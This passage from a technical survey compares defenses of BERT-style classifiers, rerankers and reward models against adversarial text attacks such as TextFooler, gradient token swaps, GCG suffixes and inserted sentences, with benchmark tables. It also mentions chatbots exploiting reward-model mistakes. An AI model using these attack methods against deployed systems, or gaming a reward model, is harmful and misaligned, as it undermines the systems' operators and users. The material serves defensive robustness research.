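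The number of passes matters more when each one runs a large language model. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by first using a language model to keep only the most important words. It then replaces some of these with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts votes only within the largest group. The certificate applies to the shortened text, so it does not cover a change that makes the language model keep different words.

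## Side-by-side comparisons under one set of attack rules

Most of the accuracies under attack reported so far come from papers that proposed a defense and also chose the attack settings. Comparing them across papers can mislead badly. On AG News, Zhang and colleagues measured 59.0% accuracy under TextFooler for BERT with PGD training and 13.6% with FreeLB. Li and colleagues had measured 24.8% with PGD and 31.6% with FreeLB, which reverses the order.

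Li and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark to remove such differences. They tested ten existing defenses and one of their own on BERT, with the same attacks and limits for all of them. The benchmark is now historical, but later papers still use its rules.

### The rules

The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, each run on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. Li and colleagues set four limits:

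- **Similarity.** A sentence encoder had to give the altered text a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- **Synonyms.** The attack could consider at most 50 replacements per word.
- **Changed words.** It could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
- **Queries.** It could submit at most 50 texts for every word in the original.

An average AG News text has 44 words, so an attack could change 13 of them and submit 2,200 texts. For an average IMDB review of 208 words, the limits were 20 changes and 10,400 texts. The query limit suits greedy attacks, which replace each word at most once. Genetic and other population-based attacks performed poorly under it in preliminary tests, so Li and colleagues left them out. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against an attacker with more time.

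Defenses could not use the attacker's synonym lists, but the defender's own lists overlapped with them a lot. About 70% of the words in the defender's lists were in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's lists contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. An attacker whose lists overlapped less with the defender's might do better.

### Results on AG News and IMDB

The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, for BERT and eight of the eleven defenses. "Augmentation" means adding the output of an attack program to the training data.

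| Defense | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
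| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, the method Li and colleagues proposed, had the highest accuracy under TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets. It also raised clean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB. RanMASK lost almost three points of clean accuracy on AG News, and ASCC lost more than four on IMDB.

Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ was nearly eight points behind RanMASK and slightly behind the original FreeLB. On IMDB, it was only 1.4 points ahead of SAFER under BERT-Attack, which is within sampling error, although the paper describes its IMDB lead as large under all three attacks.

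The ranking of the other defenses depended heavily on the dataset. Augmentation came second under TextFooler on AG News but tied for last among the defenses on IMDB, even though it has the advantage of being tailored to a known attack program. This fits the coverage problem described earlier, because a fixed set of altered texts covers far less of what an attacker can do to a long review than to a short text.

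### FreeLB++: more steps and no limit

FreeLB trains on word vectors that it shifts to raise the loss, and it shrinks any shift whose norm exceeds a limit *ε*. FreeLB++ leaves out the shrinking, so each step is simply

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *α* · *g* / ‖*g*‖

The shift still cannot grow without bound. Every step has length *α*, so if the search starts from zero,

‖*δ*ₜ‖ ≤ ‖*δ*ₜ₋₁‖ + *α* ≤ … ≤ *tα*

The number of steps *t* now determines how far the search can go. Five steps of length 0.03 can move the vectors by at most 0.15, and thirty can move them by at most 0.9. The vectors move the maximum distance only if all the steps point in the same direction.

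Li and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on AG News. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

| Limit on the shift | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.8% |

A limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit, presumably because the steps never reached it. Under BERT-Attack, removing the limit helped PGD but not FreeLB, whose accuracy was 43.6% with a limit of 0.01 and 42.5% without one. The FreeLB result matches the one column in the main table where FreeLB++ did poorly.

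Without the limit, clean accuracy peaked at five search steps for both methods, while accuracy under attack peaked at ten steps for PGD and thirty for FreeLB. Li and colleagues suggest that a short search explores too little of the space around each text, while a very long one produces vectors that no longer resemble the original text, so the model learns from misleading examples. They used thirty steps on AG News and ten on IMDB.

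These tests also show a weakness of the benchmark. Li and colleagues ran the existing methods with the settings from the original papers, but FreeLB, for example, was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Changing one setting nearly doubled PGD's score. The main table therefore compares published configurations, and some of the other defenses might also have done much better with settings chosen for robustness.

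### Shared synonym lists

DNE, ASCC and SAFER all did much better on AG News when they shared the attacker's synonym lists. Under TextFooler, DNE's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 44.9%, and SAFER's rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

All three did at least as well as augmentation with shared lists, but worse with separate lists. Some later work assumes separate lists from the start. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) propose a faster form of adversarial training for defenders who do not know the attacker's synonyms. They report that it beats other defenses against both character and word attacks.

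### When a defense hides the scores

SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of a text, then combine the results either by voting, which picks the label predicted for the most copies, or by averaging the scores for each label. Li and colleagues used averaging in the main benchmark and tested voting separately. The table gives accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack.

| Defense | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
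|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting made no difference to clean accuracy but more than doubled SAFER's accuracy under attack. Most of this gain probably comes from giving the attack less information. TextFooler keeps a word swap only if it lowers the probability of the correct label. Suppose a swap lowers that probability from 95% to 70% in all 100 copies. If the copies' probabilities are averaged, the result falls by 25 points and the attack keeps the swap. If the copies vote, the result is 100 to 0 both before and after, so the attack rejects the swap, even if one more would have changed the label.

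The RanMASK results support this explanation. Hiding 5% of an average AG News text removes about two words, and the defense was barely better than ordinary BERT when it averaged the copies' scores. The copies are so similar that voting and averaging should nearly always give the same label, yet voting added 47 points. When RanMASK hid 90% of the words, the copies disagreed more often, the vote shares gave the attack more information, and voting added only ten points.

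Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging in robustness tests. A service that reveals only labels is harder to attack, but the 78.6% figure depends on the attacker using a program designed for scores.

A model can hide the same information without any voting if it is extremely confident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this by dividing a finished model's scores *l* by a temperature *T* before the softmax:

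*p*_c = exp(*l*_c / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ / *T*)

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number *T* doesn't change which is highest, so the model labels every text as before and is exactly as robust. But a small *T* pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. If the correct label leads by 2 points, its probability is 88%, and a swap that cuts the lead to 1.8 lowers that probability to 86%. With *T* = 0.1, the leads become 20 and 18, and both probabilities round to 1 in the arithmetic networks commonly use.

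Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They also tested models that had become overconfident because their training procedure normalized the gradients. To undo the effect, an attacker chooses a new temperature that makes the probabilities realistic on held-out texts, searches for adversarial examples with those probabilities, and submits them to the original model. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

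| DeBERTa model | Ordinary attack | Attack with recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – |
| The same model with a low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD with normalized gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| ASCC with normalized gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% |

All the apparent gain under TextFooler disappeared. PGD kept a gain of about five points under another attack, PWWS, so adversarial training helped somewhat, but the ordinary test had greatly exaggerated its effect. The 2021 benchmark predates this check, so some of FreeLB++'s lead may come from confidence that hinders the attacks.

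### Altered words or shifted vectors

Altinisik and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2022. Training on altered words made their BERT classifiers more robust than training on shifted vectors, while shifted vectors gave better accuracy on ordinary text. The accuracy advantage held when they tested the IMDB classifiers on Yelp reviews, where training on shifted vectors (PGD) scored 92.1%, ordinary training 91.2% and training on altered words (A2T) 90.0%.

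The size of the shifts explains much of the disagreement. Altinisik and colleagues used three steps and a limit of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest limit in Li and colleagues' tests. Even at 0.01, PGD beat ordinary BERT by less than three points under TextFooler. Altinisik and colleagues mention the earlier finding that FreeLB works better without a limit, and say readers should treat their results for shifted vectors as lower bounds.

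Another difference is that Li and colleagues added altered texts to the training data in advance (augmentation), while Altinisik and colleagues generated them during training. Ivgi and Berant found generating them during training far more effective, so augmentation's poor result on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark doesn't show that training on altered words works poorly on that dataset. On AG News, augmentation beat both PGD and FreeLB with their published settings under TextFooler and TextBugger, which agrees with Altinisik and colleagues' results. Under BERT-Attack, it was a point behind FreeLB.

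Neither study compares the strongest version of each approach, which would require testing FreeLB++ and a model trained throughout on freshly attacked texts under the same attacks and limits.

In the 2022 comparison, back-translation had the lowest average attack success rate on IMDB, 41.6%. This method translates each training text into another language and back. The translations are not chosen to fool the model, so it is not adversarial training, yet it gave the best protection against three of the four attacks. Clean accuracy stayed at 93.4%, and training took 3.5 hours, compared with about 25 for the methods that attacked the model during training. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that back-translation did well on IMDB because long reviews allow more varied translations. On a set of shorter film reviews, it was only about as good as A2T training.

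### Higher scores under the 2021 rules

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, followed the limits of the 2021 benchmark and reported much higher scores. Their method borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It adds one transformer layer between BERT and the final classifier. If *h* stands for BERT's output vectors and *ε* for random noise, training mixes the two as

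*h*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *h* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

where *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as the noise level *t* rises. The new layer learns to predict *ε* from *h*ₜ. The finished classifier then works as follows:

1. BERT turns the text into vectors.
2. The program makes ten copies of the vectors and adds a little random noise to each.
3. The new layer predicts the noise in each copy and subtracts it, five times over.
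4. The program averages the copies, and the final classifier assigns a label.

The program adds one step's worth of noise but removes five. The idea is that an attack also disturbs the vectors, and the extra steps may remove some of that disturbance.

| Defense for BERT | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 27.1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
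| FreeLB++ | 54.7% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| DiffuseDef on top of FreeLB++ | 84.5% | 84.6% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The FreeLB++ results replicated well, all within about three points of those from 2021. Ordinary BERT scored nine points lower under TextFooler on AG News than it had in 2021, so differences of that size between papers may mean little even when the attack rules match. DiffuseDef's lead is much larger than nine points, and its clean accuracy was almost the same as FreeLB++'s.

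Adversarial training contributed little to this result. Without it, DiffuseDef still had 80.3% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. Accuracy fell to 64.2% with a single copy instead of ten, and to 57.1% without noise removal.

Part of the gain may again come from hindering the attacks. DiffuseDef draws new noise for every query, so the same text gets slightly different scores each time, and a random change can look like the effect of a word. The *DiffuseDef* paper gives this as a reason such defenses take more queries to break. An attacker could reduce the noise by submitting each text several times and averaging the scores.

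Attacks that use the model's gradients reduced DiffuseDef's accuracy further, to 59.4% on AG News with one method and 28.2% on IMDB with another. DiffuseDef still helped considerably, since FreeLB++ fell to 19.6% and 3.4% in the same tests. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published attack designed to exploit DiffuseDef's noise removal, although researchers have built such attacks against a similar defense for images. Until someone tries one on text, 84.5% is an upper limit, and the accuracy under such an attack could be much lower.

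The method also needs more computation than BERT, taking 267 billion operations to classify a 256-token text instead of 46 billion, though SAFER with ten copies took 459 billion. Training the extra layer took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while FreeLB++ training took 10.5 times as long.

Even after the benchmark appeared, some papers still mixed results from different tests. *MaskPure* (2024), a paper on another defense based on noise removal, compares that defense with the 45.3% that FreeLB++ scored on IMDB in 2021. But BERT without a defense scored 0.9% in the *MaskPure* tests, not 10.3%, so the attack was probably stronger. The same paper reports that BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 16.5% to 29.5% when the attack was limited to 12 synonyms per word instead of 50.

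### Newer encoders

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended the comparison to newer models and six datasets. It used TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings and attacked every text in each test set. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, it tested DeBERTa-v3 and BGE-M3, an encoder with 567 million parameters. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa-v3 | BGE-M3 |
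|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Fixed high temperature | 41.6% | 45.6% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Adjusted high temperature | 43.3% | 48.9% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

Without a defense, newer encoders were hardly more robust under TextFooler, although clean accuracy rose from 91.5% for BERT to 95.2% for DeBERTa-v3. They did somewhat better under TextBugger, where accuracy rose from 28.1% to 39.7%.

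PGD and FreeLB barely helped, but this does not contradict the results for FreeLB++. Wang and Lin used five steps of length 0.03, which can move the vectors by only 0.15 beyond a small random starting shift, so their limit of 1 had no effect. They did not test a longer search. Even with this short search, PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on SST-2, and FreeLB took 2.6 times as long. High-temperature training added about a tenth to training time.

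Raina and colleagues proposed high-temperature training as a real defense. It divides the model's scores by a large number during training, which forces the model to move the scores for different labels further apart. If the division stops after training, the model becomes extremely confident, which misleads attack programs, so they recalibrated the scores before testing the model. In that test, DeBERTa's accuracy on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%.

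Wang and Lin report no such recalibration. On the same reviews, their DeBERTa-v3 accuracy rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of 38 points instead of eight. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the temperatures and other training details differed, but much of the larger one could be an effect of overconfidence. High-temperature training probably does help, though by much less than the gains in the table.

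The last row of the table shows Wang and Lin's own variant, which adjusts the temperature to the model's uncertainty on each text:

*T* = 10 + 0.5 · *H*(*p*)

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the output probabilities. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so *T* only varies between 10 and about 10.35. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to explain gains of one to three points, which may instead reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

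*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested ModernBERT, a redesigned successor to BERT released in 2024, on a different task: detecting AI-generated text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an adversarially trained ModernBERT caught only 53.3% of AI-generated texts after a mixture of word-level edits. A version that also compared each text with a standardized form of itself caught 82.6%.

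## Tests against attacks the model was not trained on

The 2021 benchmark fixed the attacks so that researchers could compare defenses. A real attacker can use whatever works best against the defense in place. A transfer test imitates this by holding some attacks back from training. Researchers train a model against attack A and then measure its accuracy under three attacks:

- **Attack A itself**, to check that the training worked.
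- **A stronger version of A**, with more search steps or looser limits, to check that the model resists this kind of edit and not just one weak search.
- **An unrelated attack B**, to check whether the robustness carries over.

Some experiments described earlier partly tested whether defenses transfer to unfamiliar attacks. Yoo and Qi's training protected BERT much better against A2T, the attack used in training, than against TextFooler. Defenses built on synonym lists did worse when the attacker used different lists.

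*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines the problem in terms of perturbation sets. For a perturbation set *N*(*x*), a model's adversarial risk is its average worst-case loss:

*L*_N(*f*) = E[ max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

An attacker is unforeseen if their set *T*(*x*) contains everything in the set *S*(*x*) used for training, and more. Worst-case loss is a maximum over the attacker's set, so enlarging the set cannot lower it, and *L*_T(*f*) ≥ *L*_S(*f*). For example, if a classifier keeps 90% accuracy under attack A and 40% under attack B, its accuracy against an attacker who can use either is at most 40%. Short of paying people to attack the model, a transfer test is therefore the closest laboratory approximation to an attacker who chooses freely. Its result is still optimistic, because B comes from the researchers' own list of known attacks.

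Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran an early large test of image classifiers against attacks they were not trained on. They scaled their scores so that 100 is roughly what a model achieves after training against the test attack itself. When they quadrupled the strength of training against tiny changes to every pixel, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average over six other attacks, including artificial fog and snow, fell from 42.3 to 37.5. They also found that a weak test attack can be misleading. One model that had never trained on warped images seemed to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

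### Spam with unfamiliar alterations

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT classifier of text messages on data that included spam altered by two attacks, one that inserts a random letter into a word and one that inserts invisible characters. They then tested the classifier on seven other attacks and compared it with a version trained on all nine. The table shows the share of altered spam that each version caught for five of those seven attacks.

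| Held-out attack | No adversarial training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Neighboring letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Word replaced by a related one | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Invisible codes that reverse the text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

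Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers within a family of similar attacks but not reliably beyond it. Their results give only limited support for transfer within a family, because ordinary BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam altered by those attacks. It was severely weak only against look-alike letters. Training on the other two attacks closed about two-thirds of that gap, but the classifier still missed a fifth of the spam altered this way.

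Some of this transfer may come from the classifier treating strange characters as a sign of spam, rather than reading the altered words correctly. It could have learned to do this because all the altered training messages were spam. The attack tests could not reveal this because they contained no legitimate messages. After training on all nine attacks, false alarms on ordinary messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. The altered messages used to test that model were made before it was retrained, and a new search against the retrained model might have found more that evaded it.

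Paraphrasing gives another example of transfer between similar attacks. In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026), detectors trained on text from one paraphrasing program, DIPPER, scored above 0.94 AUC on paraphrases by GPT-5.1. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Five training methods, five attacks

The broadest transfer test of this kind is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, a February 2026 study by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin. It covers three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever, with about 110 million parameters, finds passages relevant to a query. A reranker, with about 600 million, reads each of those passages together with the query and sorts them. A reward model, with about three billion, grades a chatbot's responses.

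Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad response until it outscores a good one. One makes crude character and word edits, one uses gradients to choose token swaps, as in HotFlip, and one swaps in words suggested by a language model. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all. The fifth, which applies only to retrievers and rerankers, inserts the query into an irrelevant passage.

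Each editing attack could score up to about 131,000 altered texts, compared with 2,200 for an average AG News text under the 2021 rules. At each step, the program scored 256 altered texts and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps.

Tamber and colleagues compared five training methods:

- **Crude edits.** The program makes one random character or word edit to each training text.
- **Token swaps.** It makes one swap chosen by gradient.
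- **Shifted embeddings (PGD).** It takes one gradient step on the word vectors and trains on the result as well as the original.
- **Insertion.** It adds an unrelated sentence to a text, or the query to an irrelevant passage.
- **Paraphrasing.** A language model rewrites each text, and training penalizes any difference between the two scores.

For crude edits, token swaps and inserted sentences, the training loss is

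*L* = *L*_ranking + *w* · max(0, *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*))²

where *s* is the model's score, *x*′ is the altered text and *w* sets the strength of the training. The penalty applies only if the alteration raises the score. A sixth version combined all the methods except paraphrasing.

The tables show attack success rates at medium training strength, with the average number of edit steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

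| Reward model training | Crude edits | Token swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Insertion | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
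| Paraphrasing | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

| Reranker training | Crude edits | Token swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Crude edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
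| Shifted embeddings | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Insertion | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% |
| Paraphrasing | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% |

Training on one kind of edit helped against others. On reward models, the strongest token-swap training cut the success rate of crude edits to 30.3%, close to the 29.7% from the strongest training on crude edits themselves. But no form of edit or embedding training did much against inserted sentences. On rerankers, inserted sentences succeeded 20% to 23% of the time after such training, versus 21.1% before. Insertion training nearly eliminated these successes but made rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits. On reward models, it also helped against edits, more than training on shifted embeddings did.

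Paraphrase training did little to protect reward models and often made rerankers easier to attack. In Altinisik and colleagues' IMDB results, by contrast, back-translation gave the best average protection. The attacks there replaced words while limiting changes in meaning, whereas Tamber and colleagues let the text turn into nonsense, which no paraphrase resembles.

The retriever remained the easiest to break. Even after combined training, token swaps succeeded every time, and the average number of steps rose only from 16 to 24. Inserted sentences succeeded 10.4% of the time, down from 31.2%.

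For classifiers, the pattern of transfer is more informative than the success rates. Classifiers, like ranking models, compare scores, and attacks on both try to push a wrong score above the right one. The success rates are less comparable because an attack on a classifier has to preserve the true label, while these ranking attacks could rewrite most of a text. In one example, 113 language-model swaps moved a passage about trees to the top of the results for a query about caffeine, but the passage then discussed coffee cravings, so its higher rank was partly deserved. Inserted sentences also counted as successful even if they raised the score only slightly, which often would not change a classifier's label.

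### Small budgets make models look robust

Tamber and colleagues also attacked two retrievers with crude edits, using a smaller search that scored 64 texts at each of up to 128 steps. One was an ordinary retriever, and the other had strong training against such edits.

| Retriever | Success with small budget | Success with large budget |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained on crude edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

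With the small budget, the training seems to stop nearly all attacks, but with 16 times as many scored texts, most succeed. Even the small budget allows about 8,200 scored texts, nearly four times the 2021 limit for an average AG News text. The comparison is loose because the 2021 rules also limited how much an attack could change a text's meaning and what share of its words it could change, but it suggests that some high accuracies under attack would fall with a longer search.

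The training does slow the attacker down, though. With the large budget, the average number of steps rises from 63 to 263.

### Training at different layers

In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) varied where the attack took place. Their main network is a small transformer that compresses a sentence, sends it over a noisy radio channel and reconstructs it. They assumed an attacker inside the system who could shift the vectors at one of three points: the embeddings, the output of the encoder's three transformer layers, or the compressed signal. They trained the network with PGD at one point, attacked it at all three, and scored how well the reconstructed words matched the original from 0 to 1.

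Adversarial training at the embeddings raised the score under embedding attacks from about 0.71 to 0.85. It also raised the score under attacks at the encoder output from 0.10 to about 0.72, more than the 0.64 reached by training at the encoder output. Training at the encoder output lowered the score under embedding attacks from 0.71 to about 0.27. A likely reason is that a shifted embedding passes through every later layer, so all of them learn to handle disturbed inputs, while a shift at the encoder output does not pass through the earlier layers.

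This reconstruction result did not extend to sentiment classification. When Slim and colleagues trained the network on SST-2 and Yelp reviews, three of the four defenses, including training at the embeddings, produced classifiers that gave nearly every text the same label. Training at the compressed signal produced a working classifier, but under embedding attacks it scored 5 to 11 points lower than an undefended classifier on SST-2 and about 31 points lower on Yelp.

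The shifts were probably too large for this task. Each number in a vector could change by up to 0.3. An average SST-2 sentence has 15 tokens with 128 numbers each, so the norm of the total shift could reach about 13. The largest norm allowed in the FreeLB experiments was 0.6, although the two models' embeddings may differ in scale. Slim and colleagues suspect that limits of 0.1 or less would avoid the collapse.

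In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained a working classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, to recognize descriptions of people being injured. During training, they shifted either the embeddings or the output of the third of its 24 layers. They then tested it on deceptive texts that people had written for an earlier project. The gain on a combined measure of clean and robust performance was 1.1% greater with shifts at the third layer than with shifts to the embeddings. This small difference is compatible with the reconstruction result, since a shift at the third layer still passes through most of the network.

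### Does combined training generalize?

Combined training was usually the most robust option in Tamber and colleagues' tests, and it hardly affected ordinary performance. The average reranking score rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and reward-model accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. The question is whether combined training teaches a model something general or only increases the number of specific attacks it can handle.

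Attacks seem to fall into families, so training on one or two members of a family might protect against the rest. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training chatbots on a combination of altered prompts and shifted embeddings also protected them against attacks outside the training set. Tamber and colleagues ran a less predictable test by using their reward models to train a chatbot. A chatbot trained this way learns to produce whatever earns a high score, including low-quality answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with a robust reward model, by 46% to 43% of comparisons in one setting and 46% to 40% in another, with the rest tied. The advantage was statistically significant but modest.

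Adversarial training also made a classifier harder to fool when people could attack it however they liked. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), paid contractors working without software help took 20 minutes on average to fool the original classifier. They could still fool a classifier trained on earlier attacks, but it took them 44 minutes on average.

The argument for training on more attacks is that the largest gains came only after researchers added the tested attack to the training. Inserted sentences stopped working on rerankers when training included insertions, and the spam classifier caught nearly all look-alike letters only after it had trained on them. Kang and colleagues found that training on two attacks at once doubled the computation but raised the average score against unfamiliar attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, 100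 rounds of attack and retraining raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy under trigger phrases from 3% to 49%, but the test used the same kind of trigger, so the result is not evidence of transfer to other attacks.

The combined models faced one editing attack that was not in their training, the language-model swaps. Its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0% on reward models and from 93.8% to 92.4% on rerankers, and stayed at 100% on retrievers. The attack took 30% to 71% more steps on average. As with the caffeine query, the higher scores of some edited texts may have been justified.

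On this evidence, combined training makes unfamiliar attacks harder but does not reliably stop them. It is also hard to tell in advance which attacks belong to the same family. Look-alike letters and inserted letters are both character edits, yet training on one left a large gap in robustness to the other. A more direct test would repeat the combined training several times, leaving out a different family each time and attacking the model with the one left out.

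## Scaling studies from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Apart from some chatbots and reward models, most models described so far have a few hundred million parameters or fewer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The largest is about 34 times the size of BERT-large.

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little besides size. Howe and colleagues also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family with fewer sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples of a task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy among repeated training runs.

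| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
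| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The attacks leave the original text alone and add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, at the end. A spam email followed by ten odd words is still spam, so the true label rarely changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token endings. Howe and colleagues searched them in three ways:

- **RandomToken** tries ten random tokens at a time until the label changes or the budget runs out.
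- **GCG (greedy coordinate gradient)** starts with ten arbitrary tokens. In each iteration, it uses the gradient to list promising replacements, as HotFlip does, tests 128 of them and keeps the best.
- **BEAST** builds an ending of 25 tokens one at a time. At each step it extends seven candidate endings in seven ways each and keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

### Size without adversarial training

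Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models were more robust on average, but the benefit varied widely between tasks. On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of the reviews that the smallest model had classified correctly, but on less than 20% of those that the largest model had classified correctly. On Spam, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Size also had less effect under RandomToken and BEAST than under GCG.

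The IMDB result comes from a light attack, since ten iterations of GCG test only 1,280 texts. On three of the other tasks, Howe and colleagues used just two iterations to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%. Because the number of iterations varies between tasks, the rates are useful for comparing model sizes within a task, but not for comparing tasks.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models owe some of their robustness to their training data, much of which larger models wrote. If so, training on larger models' text can make a small model more robust on an easy task.

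Chance also makes the effect of model size hard to measure. In an earlier report on the same project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models from several checkpoints saved during the last 3% of pretraining. The resulting classifiers differed a lot in robustness, even though the checkpoints should be nearly equivalent. Together, the choice of checkpoint and the random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Comparing one small model with one large one therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

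Later results also show no reliable benefit from scale. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares reward models with one, three and eight billion parameters. As far as its authors know, none had adversarial training. The three-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as the models grew.

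### How success grows with the attacker's compute

The attacker's compute had a much more regular effect. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

log₁₀( *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) ) = *a* · log₁₀ *κ* + *b*

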